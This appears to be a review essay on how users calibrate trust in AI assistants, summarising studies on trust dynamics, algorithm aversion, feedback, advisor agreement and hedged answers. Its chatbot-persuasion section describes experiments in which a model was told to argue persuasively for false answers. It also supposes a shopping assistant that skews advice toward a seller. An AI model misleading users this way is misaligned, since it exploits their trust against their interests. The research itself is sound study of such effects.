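Trust settles at the machine's true reliability, r, only if the user gives successes and failures equal weight, or if the machine is always right or always wrong. Suppose a user gives failures a weight of 50 and successes a weight of 20, values that Guo and Yang use as an illustration. Her trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at 78%, and her trust in one that is right 70% of the time settles at 48%. Her trust would stay too low however many answers she saw, whereas the half-step user's would reach the true reliability given enough answers.

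Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people supervising four simulated drones. Participants steered with a joystick while checking the drones' photographs for threats, helped by a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the model used the fitted weights of the other 38, the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. Guo and Yang had to adapt the earlier models to use only the machine's record of successes and failures, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Most people's trust soon settled, so a harder test would be to beat the guess that trust stays at the person's last reported rating.

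For most of the 39 participants, the fitted weight was higher for failures than for successes. This is better evidence of a bias against failure than the raw changes in trust are, but a larger study suggests the bias is concentrated in a minority of users.

### Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers and oscillators

Guo and Yang noticed that their model predicted some people's trust well and others' badly, and that a few people reported almost no trust throughout. They sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose ratings matched the model's predictions, "disbelievers", whose trust was always low, and "oscillators", whose trust swung widely. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same groups among 130 people doing a similar drone task with a less accurate detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time.

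| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Typical trust (geometric mean) | 57% | 12% | 38% |
| Fitted weight of a success | 2.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Fitted weight of a failure | 1.88 | 6.48 | 0.07 |
| Followed the detector without checking | 42% of trials | 18% | 40% |
| Total score out of 1,500 | 1,082 | 963 | 1,087 |

The Bayesian decision makers gave successes slightly more weight than failures, on average. The disbelievers gave a failure about 15 times the weight of a success. With those weights, trust in a detector that is right 66% of the time settles at about 11%, close to what they reported. (The oscillators' weights mean little, because the model fits them poorly.)

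The name "Bayesian decision maker" can overstate how much a person learned. It means that the model with adjustable weights predicted the person's ratings well, and that model also fits people who learn very little. The average starting values for this group imply an initial trust of about 64%, close to the detector's accuracy. They also imply a prior with the weight of roughly 175 answers, so 100 trials could hardly have changed that trust. Averages of fitted values are rough, but these suggest that many people in the group were well calibrated because their initial trust was already about right.

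Because of their distrust, the disbelievers checked the photographs themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian group. This left the disbelievers less time for steering. They scored lower on steering and were not significantly better at finding threats.

Chung and Yang also tried to use a questionnaire to predict which group a person would belong to. Disbelievers expected less of automation, and oscillators scored higher on cheerfulness and energy, among other traits. The study compared 28 traits and found differences in seven, though one or two differences could be expected by chance. A decision tree based on those seven traits classified new participants correctly 70% of the time. But 70% of participants were Bayesian decision makers, so guessing "Bayesian" every time would do about as well. The tree did identify some disbelievers and oscillators, whom that guess would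 always miss, but the evidence that personality predicts how someone's trust will change is weak.

### Early and late mistakes

If an assistant makes one mistake in 14 answers, a Bayesian user ends up with the same belief about it wherever the mistake occurs, and so does a user in Guo and Yang's model. An early mistake causes a larger immediate drop in trust than a later one, but the correct answers that follow make up the difference.

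Some people may update more simply, by moving their trust a fixed fraction of the way toward each new outcome. Suppose a user starts at 80% and moves a tenth of the way toward 100% after each right answer and toward 0% after each mistake. If she sees one mistake and then 13 right answers, she ends at 93%. If the mistake comes last, she ends at 85%. A Bayesian with a prior of 80% worth ten observations ends at 87.5% in both cases. The fixed fraction produces a recency effect, in which the latest result counts too much. But this user would notice sooner than the Bayesian if the assistant suddenly got worse.

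*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested how the timing of an error affected trust among 364 people. Participants watched an AI classify 14 images, either as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The false alarm was either severe or mild, as rated by a separate group. Afterwards, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5.

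Average trust was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last, so timing alone made little difference. But when the mistake came last, trust averaged 2.72 if it was severe and 3.35 if it was mild. In the military setting, trust after a severe final mistake was 0.85 points lower than in the matching group that saw no mistake. In the social media setting, the drop was 0.55 points and could have been due to chance.

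This is suggestive evidence of a recency effect for serious errors. Each of the 16 conditions had about 23 participants. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no mistake, the interaction between timing and severity was no longer statistically significant (p = .08). The setting also made no significant difference in the overall analysis, so the study doesn't establish that people forgive late errors on social media but not in the military. Participants rated their trust only once, right after the last image, so the study can't show how long the drop lasts.

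Earlier experiments with robots gave conflicting results on when an error damages trust most. Freel and colleagues report that one found a failure at the end of a task the most damaging, while another found that severe errors did more harm at the beginning. An early error may reduce trust more in the moment but leave time for recovery. One participant whose AI failed on the first image said it "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool."

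Unlike the timing of a mistake, its severity can be a good reason to lose more trust. A serious mistake shows how much damage the next one could do. A user has more to fear from an assistant that confuses two medicines than from one that confuses two restaurants. But severity alone isn't evidence of a higher error rate, so a user is wrong to expect more errors just because one was serious. The ratings from 1 to 5 don't show whether a user expects more harmful errors or more frequent ones.

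### Mistakes on easy tasks

Language models can fail at tasks most people find easy and succeed at tasks most people can't do, which researchers call a jagged frontier of capabilities. A person who can't add 7 and 5 probably can't prepare a tax return, but a similar error by a model is less reliable evidence that it will fail at harder tasks.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) reports laboratory experiments in which people predicted ChatGPT's performance on mathematics problems. ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard humans found the problems, but participants still relied heavily on human difficulty, which Dreyfuss and Raux call "human projection". Their mistaken beliefs could persist even after they had seen many results, and led some to use the AI too much and others too little.

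This error differs from conservative updating. Someone who adjusts her trust too little after each answer will slowly learn how often an assistant is right on a given kind of question. Someone who sorts questions by the wrong feature can keep an accurate tally and still make bad predictions. If she sorts problems by how hard she finds them, and the assistant's failures follow some other pattern, her tallies won't help her decide which answers to accept. When Dreyfuss and Raux made the AI seem less human, fewer people overused it.

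*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. In the study, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then saw a summary of its results.

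Next, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for each one it drew correctly. The computer picked a random price, and participants who bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. People do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them, because their bid can't raise the price and bidding too low only risks missing a good deal.

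Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. To someone who took the observed success rate at face value and didn't mind risk, the chance they were bidding on would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. From one error to five, bids fell by 6 cents, while the tool's record implied a fall of 20. A Bayesian would respond this weakly if her prior carried as much weight as about 23 observations. But participants also had to write the description for the tool, so doubts about their own skill may have lowered their bids and made them less sensitive to the tool's record. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the weak response, since participants had just seen the summary.

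The difficulty of the failed tasks made no significant difference to the bids, which averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. In a questionnaire, however, participants' expectations of AI became significantly less favorable after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones. Perhaps errors on easy tasks change what people think of AI without much effect on what they will pay to use it.

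Averaging bids may also hide what participants learned about where the tool fails. A well-calibrated participant who had seen it fail on simple diagrams would bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out in her average. To detect this learning, researchers would have to compare bids on the kind of diagram the tool got wrong with bids on the kind it got right.

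Anthis and colleagues suggest that users may accept an unusual pattern of errors if it is easy to notice. For example, people use calculators to find square roots even though calculators can't hold a conversation. In the experiment, the errors depended on the size of the diagram, which is visible at a glance. A chatbot's errors may depend on features of a question that users can't see, and the experiment didn't test that case.

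### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported that people abandon a good algorithm after seeing it make a few mistakes, which seems odd if users update too cautiously. In the first of its five studies, 361 people used data from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had performed, and a statistical model did the same. Some participants first saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, by themselves or by both, while others saw none. Everyone then chose whether their pay for the next ten forecasts would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

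People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. The same happened in a second task, in which participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers and made errors nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model outperform them, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

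In the first study, participants who had seen no results expected the model to come within five percentile points of the truth 47% of the time. Those who had seen only the model's 15 forecasts expected 28%, but the actual figure was about 18%. Participants who turned away from the model therefore still overestimated its accuracy, as one would expect of people who update too little.

In the larger of the two airline studies, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly right and how many they would themselves. The table compares the estimates of people who had seen no results with those of people who had seen ten forecasts by the forecaster they were judging, either the model or themselves.

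| Forecaster | Expected with no results | Expected after ten forecasts | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical model | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| Participant | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

Both estimates were about half as high among those who had seen results, but still far above the truth. On this measure, people judged the model no more harshly than themselves. Their confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, followed a different pattern. Confidence in the model was lower among those who had seen its forecasts (3.34) than among those who had seen no results (3.75). Participants' confidence in their own forecasts was 2.78 with results and 2.92 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

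When people must choose between two forecasters, a modest change in belief can completely change their behavior. For example, the half-step user's estimate of an assistant falls from 80% to 66% after ten answers. If she thinks she would be right 70% of the time on her own, she goes from accepting all its answers to accepting none. Her estimate is still too high, since the assistant is right only 30% of the time, but switching is a good decision. Dietvorst's participants made a bad decision, partly because they also overestimated themselves. In the first study, those who had seen only the model's forecasts expected their own to be close enough 33% of the time, but the true figure was about 14%.

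Conservative updating and algorithm aversion are therefore compatible, but beliefs about accuracy don't explain all of the aversion. Most people who were equally confident in the model and in themselves relied on themselves. In the larger airline study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 63% of those who hadn't seen its results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Seeing errors seems to make people more reluctant to use an algorithm than their reported beliefs about its accuracy would explain, although a rating scale may also be too crude to measure all of the lost confidence.

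Part of the reason may be that people want to keep some control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users have this option because they can edit a draft or use only part of a plan.

People sometimes start out trusting an algorithm more than human judgment. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Similarly, in the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who hadn't seen the model's forecasts had more confidence in the model than in themselves.

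People often keep following a chatbot's advice when they have good reason to stop. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, most participants still followed the advice after four wrong answers in a row. Those participants were unsure of the answer themselves, and they decided about one question at a time. Dietvorst's participants had to choose one forecaster for all the forecasts that counted toward their pay, so those who had lost some confidence in the model couldn't use it only for the cases where they felt least sure.

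## Learning an assistant's accuracy with and without feedback

Users can learn how accurate an assistant is only if they find out which of its answers are right. A programmer who runs an assistant's code finds out in seconds, but someone who asks about a rash or a lease may never know. Jones and colleagues tested this in their first three experiments, all with undergraduates at one American university. Participants learned to rely less on a chatbot that was always wrong, but only if the screen showed them the correct answers.

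### Five conversations with feedback

Participants first answered the 30 two-option questions, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. They got 49% right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

The first four conversations established the chatbot's track record. The researchers picked two questions the participant had answered correctly and two they had answered wrongly, all with high confidence (91% on average). Depending on the group, the chatbot argued for the correct answer on all four, on two or on none. In every group, it agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. The chatbot that was always right supported the participant's two correct answers and disputed the two wrong ones, while the chatbot that was always wrong did the reverse.

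For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose a question the participant felt unsure about (21% confidence on average, where 0% means having no idea). The chatbot always disagreed with the participant and was correct about half the time.

In the first experiment, 123 participants saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, the chatbot persuaded 95% of participants if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right twice and 61% if it had always been wrong. The difference between 95% and 61% was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to show that the 80% rate differed from either of the others.

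The record began to matter within the first four conversations. When the chatbot disagreed with participants, its persuasion rate rose from 80% on the first question to 95% on the fourth if it was always right. The rate fell from 77% to 54% if the chatbot was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% if it was always wrong. (The gap on the first question can't be due to the record, because there wasn't one yet. The chatbot was arguing for a true answer in one group and a false one in the other.)

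The always-wrong chatbot's persuasion rate then rose again, from 35% to 61%, on the fifth question, probably because participants were much less sure of their own answers. An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar effect of confidence. Participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they rated their own confidence at 1 out of 5, and 35.9% when they rated it at 5.

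A firm prior could also explain part of the 61%. If a Bayesian user initially expects 80% accuracy, with a prior equivalent to ten observations, she still expects 57% after four wrong answers in a row. Since the chatbot was right only half the time on the fifth question, following it didn't improve participants' accuracy, which was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. But their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

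### The same conversations without feedback

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 new students, who never saw the correct answers. On the fifth question, the chatbot persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right twice and 89% if it had always been wrong. Its persuasion rate did not consistently rise or fall over the first four conversations in any group.

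Because the first two experiments ran at different times, their participants might have differed in motivation or attitude to AI. The third experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. Persuasion was also harder, because the last question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Fewer than 3% of participants would have switched by chance. Some participants had conversations with the chatbot, while others received only the one-line hints. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

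| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded slightly more people than the always-right one, though the difference could be due to chance. With feedback, 21% of people followed the always-wrong chatbot, which was not significantly more than expected by chance.

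In conversations, feedback increased reliance on the always-right chatbot about as much as it reduced reliance on the always-wrong one. The always-right chatbot persuaded 67% of participants who received feedback and 38% of those who didn't. The always-wrong chatbot persuaded 21% with feedback and 48% without. With roughly 50 people in each group, gaps of 29 and 27 points are unlikely to be due to chance. These results complicate the researchers' conclusion that people lose trust in language models rather than gain it. Reliance had more room to rise here because participants were very sure of their own answers. The increase was harmful on the last question, where the chatbot used its good reputation to argue for a false answer.

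Feedback also showed participants that two of the four answers they had felt sure about were wrong. This may have made them more willing to defer to the chatbot. But they learned this whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so it can't explain why one chatbot persuaded 67% and the other 21%.

An assistant that is always wrong should be easy to tell from one that is always right. People who can't do this without feedback would probably find it even harder to tell an assistant that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time. In other ways, the experiments may have made learning harder than it is in everyday use. The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to state falsehoods, whereas an assistant that makes an honest mistake might express doubt or back down when a user objects. The students earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they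 had little reason to examine the arguments closely. They also had only five conversations, all in one session, so the experiments can't show what someone might notice over months.

### Whether the chatbot earns trust or its answers do

A good record could increase reliance in two ways. Users might come to trust the chatbot as a conversational partner, or they might simply learn that its recommendation is a valid cue, as they might learn that a falling barometer usually means rain. The one-line hints test the second possibility, because they offer no reasons and no chance to build rapport.

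Feedback made the assistant's record matter for both hints and conversations, and the researchers' planned test found no significant difference between the two effects (p = .57). If a good record worked mainly through rapport, it should have mattered much less for hints. The researchers therefore lean toward the simpler explanation that a conversation makes any answer more persuasive, while feedback separately teaches users how much to trust the assistant's answers.

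The result depends partly on how the effect is measured. The gap between the good and bad assistants was 46 percentage points for conversations and 19 for hints. The difference looks smaller in odds, which the planned test compared. A good record multiplied the odds of switching by about eight for conversations and five for hints. On a secondary measure, the change in participants' confidence, the record mattered more in conversations (37 points against 18), but this result was barely significant. Rapport may therefore have contributed. A learned cue also can't easily explain why human advisors in the fourth experiment gained almost nothing from a perfect record.

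Participants who received feedback almost completely stopped following the always-wrong hints. Over the first four questions, the share who switched answers when the hint disagreed with them fell from 29% to 4%. With the always-wrong chatbot, the share fell from 61% to 42%, a decline that could be due to chance. Unlike a hint, which people can judge only by its record, a chatbot can offer a new argument each time.

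### What users notice but don't act on

Participants who received no feedback noticed some of the chatbot's errors. In the second experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Yet 89% of the participants whose chatbot had been wrong in all four conversations still followed it on the fifth question.

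Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not confident enough to conclude the chatbot was unreliable. Suppose a student feels sure that a sealed jar weighs the same after the flies inside it take off, and the chatbot disagrees. She finds its argument weak and keeps her answer, but she may see this as a difference of opinion rather than an error by the chatbot. Such caution was reasonable in these experiments, since half of the confident answers participants discussed were wrong.

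The survey ratings from the second experiment also reflected the chatbot's errors only roughly. Participants rated the always-wrong chatbot lower than the always-right one, but no lower than the one that was right half the time.

Whatever participants had noticed by the time they filled in the survey, they don't seem to have used it on the fifth question. A vague suspicion could lower a rating without changing a yes-or-no decision. Participants were 23% confident in their answer to that question, which amounts to giving it about a 61% chance of being right. Someone in that position should switch if she expects the chatbot to be right more than 61% of the time, so her estimate could fall from 85% to 70% without affecting her choice. Her confidence after the conversation should still have been lower, but participants' confidence moved toward the chatbot's answer by 46 points when the chatbot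 had always been right and by 45 points when it had always been wrong.

The third experiment provides weak evidence of learning without feedback. In the first conversation, the chatbot was about as persuasive when it argued for false answers as when it argued for true ones (59% against 65%). The gap grew over the next three conversations, possibly because participants were starting to distrust the always-wrong chatbot. If so, the distrust had disappeared by the last question, when that chatbot persuaded 48%.

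Even with feedback, participants couldn't tell why the chatbot was wrong. At the end of the first experiment, they rated how likely it was that the chatbot had made honest errors and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. For the always-wrong chatbot, the averages were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The two ratings were also nearly equal in the other groups. The chatbot was in fact following instructions, and it could have answered the questions correctly if asked to.

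Users who are told that an answer was wrong don't learn why the assistant gave it. A long run of errors can suggest something other than guessing, since an assistant that guessed between two options would get four in a row wrong only one time in 16. But these questions often misled people, and only 19% of students in an earlier test got the hardest one right, so an honest assistant with common misconceptions might also have missed all four. In two of the conversations, the always-wrong chatbot supported the participant's own mistake, which doesn't look much like sabotage.

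What a user should do next depends on whether the assistant made an honest mistake or was following instructions that bias its advice. An assistant that makes honest mistakes may still be safe for work she can check, and there is no particular reason for its errors to favor anyone. A shopping assistant instructed to promote certain products will err in the seller's favor, and may be accurate about everything else. If she takes its bad advice for an honest mistake, she has no reason to be more careful when it recommends something to buy.

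### When true answers are more persuasive

If false answers are harder to defend than true ones, users who never learn which answers were right might still protect themselves by rejecting bad arguments one by one, without forming any opinion of the assistant.

The first experiment offered little support for this idea. On the fifth question, the chatbot persuaded 82% of participants when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first two experiments combined, however, true answers to the first question persuaded 84% of participants and false ones 57%. Participants had been confident about the first question and unsure about the fifth.

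To study the effect of confidence, the researchers pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments. In each conversation, a model disagreed with the participant, and the model's record did not indicate whether it was right this time. The table shows the persuasion rates their statistical model predicts.

| | Participant 50% confident | Participant 90% confident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant wrong, model argues for the truth | 83% | 77% |
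| Participant right, model argues for a falsehood | 82% | 60% |

When people were 50% confident, true and false answers were about equally persuasive. When they were 90% confident, true answers had a 17-point advantage, mostly because people who were right and confident resisted false ones. They may have known something that contradicted the argument, whereas unsure people have less to check it against.

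This protection covers few of the questions people are likely to ask. Participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to consult an assistant about things they don't already know. General knowledge of a subject didn't seem to help either, since students who reported more expertise in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation on the questionnaire.

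The advantage of true answers also depended on conversation. Among participants without feedback in the third experiment, the chatbot persuaded 81% in the first four conversations when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. With one-line hints instead, the figures were 25% and 32%, so the true answers were no more plausible by themselves.

The models gave up their assigned position in 8% of conversations when defending a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 when defending a true one. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day ten. Models that had to argue for day five, when the answer is day nine, gave up 54% of the time. Without the conversations in which a model gave up, the overall advantage of true answers just missed statistical significance (p = .053), although the effect of confidence became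 stronger.

Truth itself may not have made the difference. The true answer was usually also the one a model would have given without an assigned position. Models may argue better for their default answers, and if so, users would have no protection when a model's default answer is wrong.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Jones and colleagues had expected some learning without feedback, because earlier studies of advice had found it. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), participants guessed when historical events had happened and received another person's estimate with a range around it. They could tell good advisors from bad ones without learning the correct dates. An advisor who puts the signing of the US Constitution between 1100 and 2020 clearly knows little, and one who says 1450 is clearly wrong. One who says 1778 probably knows something, even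 if the participant isn't sure of the year. Advice that only picks one of two options reveals much less about the advisor's knowledge, and a chatbot can make a poor choice sound reasonable.

Even with two options, a user can learn something by counting how often an advisor agrees with her. If she is right a share a of the time, the advisor is right a share b of the time, and their errors are independent, then they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

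agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A user who is right 71% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on about 62% of questions, and with a 60% accurate one on about 54%. The better advisor agrees with her more often, so she can use agreement to rank them. But if she treats the agreement rate as the advisor's accuracy, she will underestimate a good advisor, because she counts her own mistakes against it.

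Agreement is also a weak signal of accuracy. Here, a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. In general, the difference is multiplied by 2a − 1, where a is the user's own accuracy. A user who is right half the time therefore agrees with every advisor on half the questions, however accurate the advisor is. Participants in the chatbot experiments were right 49% of the time, so they could have learned almost nothing from agreement. The researchers also fixed the chatbot's agreement at two out of four in every group.

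Users can do better by taking their own confidence into account. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) tested this idea, which the researchers call the "agreement-in-confidence" heuristic. Someone who is 95% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia can treat an advisor who says Sydney as 95% likely to be wrong. If she is only 55% sure of an answer, she learns almost nothing about the advisor from a disagreement. She can add up these probabilities to get a rough score for each advisor, which will be accurate if her confidence is well founded.

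In one experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes, shown for a fraction of a second, contained more dots. Four virtual advisors gave their opinions, two with 80% accuracy and two with 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest received no feedback on individual answers. Even without feedback, participants changed their judgments more in response to the more accurate advisors. They also rated those advisors as more competent, though that difference fell just short of significance (p = .07). The groups with and without feedback didn't differ reliably, but 23 people in each group are too few to show that feedback makes no difference.

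The participants met each advisor 100 times. Someone as accurate as they were could choose between two advisors by preferring the one who agreed with her more often. She would choose an 80% accurate advisor over a 60% accurate one nearly nine times in ten after 100 encounters with each, but only about six times in ten after four. Users might therefore learn something about an assistant's accuracy without feedback over hundreds of questions, provided they are right more often than chance.

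The method fails when the advisor makes the same mistakes as the user. In the second experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung, the advisors' accuracy varied independently of how often they agreed with the participant. Participants without feedback rated advisors who agreed more often as more competent, but rated accurate and inaccurate advisors similarly. Accuracy had a small effect on how much the advice changed their judgments, and agreement had a larger one. Agreement made some difference even to participants who received feedback.

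Without feedback, people judge a model's accuracy partly by how often it agrees with them. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 people to predict whether participants in speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. On the first 20 cases, which people tended to feel confident about, everyone's model was right 70% of the time, but its predictions matched the majority opinion on 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases, depending on the group. Nobody learned the outcomes. All the groups then saw the same ten predictions on cases that people found harder to judge. Those whose model had agreed with them more often believed it was more accurate and followed it more often, even when it was wrong.

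In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases how accurate the model had been overall, either 50% or 80%. This accuracy then affected how much participants relied on the model, while how often they had agreed with it earlier had no clear effect. This suggests that people use agreement as a stand-in for accuracy and mostly stop doing so when they have a better measure.

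*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments, with 360 participants, on which advisors people choose to consult. When one advisor was more accurate and the other agreed with them more, participants who received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. Without feedback, preferences varied widely, with some participants choosing the more accurate advisor and others the one who agreed with them more.

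Agreeing with someone doesn't always raise an advisor's reputation. *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which advice that matched what participants already had reason to believe hardly changed their view of its quality and didn't increase demand for it. The advice still influenced their guesses, however good or bad they thought it was. The effect of agreement may depend on the task, and people may follow advice without first judging the advisor.

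### Which everyday uses give feedback

Participants in the feedback groups of the chatbot experiments saw the correct answer at once and had no reason to doubt it. Few everyday uses provide feedback nearly as fast and reliable. Jones and colleagues note that feedback may come late, depend on many things besides the advice, or never come. The table applies these distinctions to some common uses.

| Use | What the user finds out | Why the result can mislead |
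| --- | --- | --- |
| Running code or a spreadsheet formula | Within seconds, whether it works | Security holes and rare bugs may not show |
| A fact in a reference work | Within minutes, if the user looks it up | The user may check only answers that look doubtful |
| A recipe or a household repair | Within hours, whether it succeeded | The user may have made the mistake |
| Treatment of a minor illness | Within days or weeks, whether symptoms improve | Many illnesses get better without treatment |
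| A job application or business decision | Within weeks or months, the result | Competitors and luck also affect it |
| Career choice or long-term investment | After years, how things turned out | The user can't see how the alternative would have gone |
| Historical, political or relationship questions | Often nothing | There may be no agreed answer |

Even feedback that seems clear can be nearly useless for judging an assistant's accuracy. Suppose 90% of people with a cough recover within two weeks if they follow good advice, and 80% recover if they follow bad advice. A user who recovers should increase her odds that the advice was good by only one-eighth, though she may take her recovery as confirmation.

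People may also see the results of only some of the advice they get. Lu and Yin give the example of a college that uses a model to select students and never learns how the applicants it turned down would have done. A user who rejects an assistant's plan for a job interview won't find out whether it would have worked. If early mistakes lead her to stop using the assistant to plan interviews, she won't see evidence that might change her mind.

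Calibration takes longer when users rarely learn whether an answer was right. If a user needs to see the results of about 90 answers but learns the outcome of only one in ten, she will have to ask roughly 900 questions. She might instead judge the assistant by its performance on tasks she can check, but a programmer who sees its code work every day learns little about the quality of its legal advice.

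Good and bad financial advice can be hard to tell apart. In an online experiment with real incentives, *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, by Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, found that some people judged advice by signals unrelated to its quality. Participants also showed some tendency to stay with the adviser they had already chosen.

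## Confident and fluent answers

Users who never learn which answers were right can judge an assistant only by its replies. Suppose a man asks whether honey goes bad. The reply could state its answer confidently ("No") or tentatively ("I'm not sure, but I don't think so"). Its explanation could be fluent, meaning easy to read, or so clumsy that he has to read it twice. The reply could be one line long or run to four paragraphs about sugar and bacteria. It could also be more or less conversational, for example by mentioning his remark that the jar has been open since spring. A developer can change any of these features without changing the others, and none of them determines whether the answer is correct.

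People easily confuse stated confidence, length, fluency and conversational form, but these cues can differ a lot in how well they indicate accuracy. Stated confidence would be very useful if a model sounded sure only when it was probably right. The other three depend more on how developers train and instruct the model, so they are less likely to vary with accuracy.

### How people read expressions of doubt

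*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it. The table shows some of the phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
| --- | --- |
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess | 16% |
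| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that 25 people judged each phrase. With so few people, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance. The overall pattern is much too strong to be chance. People almost never relied on an answer that began with "I'm not sure", and almost always relied on one that began with "I am certain". "I would answer" doesn't mention confidence, yet people relied on it as often as "fairly sure", perhaps because they assume that a speaker who expresses no doubt has little.

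Such a strong reaction to doubt can lead to underreliance. Suppose an assistant is right 60% of the time when it says it isn't sure, and the user's own guess would be right 30% of the time. If she can't look the answer up, rejecting the assistant's answer for her own guess halves her chance of being right.

In an experiment for *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them a language model's answers with expressions of uncertainty. First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." lowered participants' confidence in the system, made them less likely to agree with it, and made their own answers more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

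Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. Perhaps readers take "It's not clear" to mean that doctors disagree, so the assistant's answer seems as good as anyone's, but take "I'm not sure" to mean that someone else might know better. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and finding a significant effect for only one type of phrase is weak evidence that their effects differ.

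If an assistant hedged every answer, users would trust its right answers less as well as its wrong ones. Hedging improves calibration only if the assistant hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong, so the next step was to find out whether a model has information about how likely its answers are to be wrong, and whether users receive that information.

### What a model knows and what its users think it knows

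A language model produces text by giving each possible next piece of text a probability. On a multiple-choice question, these probabilities show how strongly the model favors its answer. Users normally don't see them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this internal confidence with users' own estimates of the model's accuracy.

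The two main experiments had 301 participants, all living in the United States. Each participant rated 40 answers from one of three models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions with four options, ranging from high-school to professional level, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a word or two. For the trivia questions, the researchers measured internal confidence by asking the model whether its answer was true or false and recording the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw only the question, the answer and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

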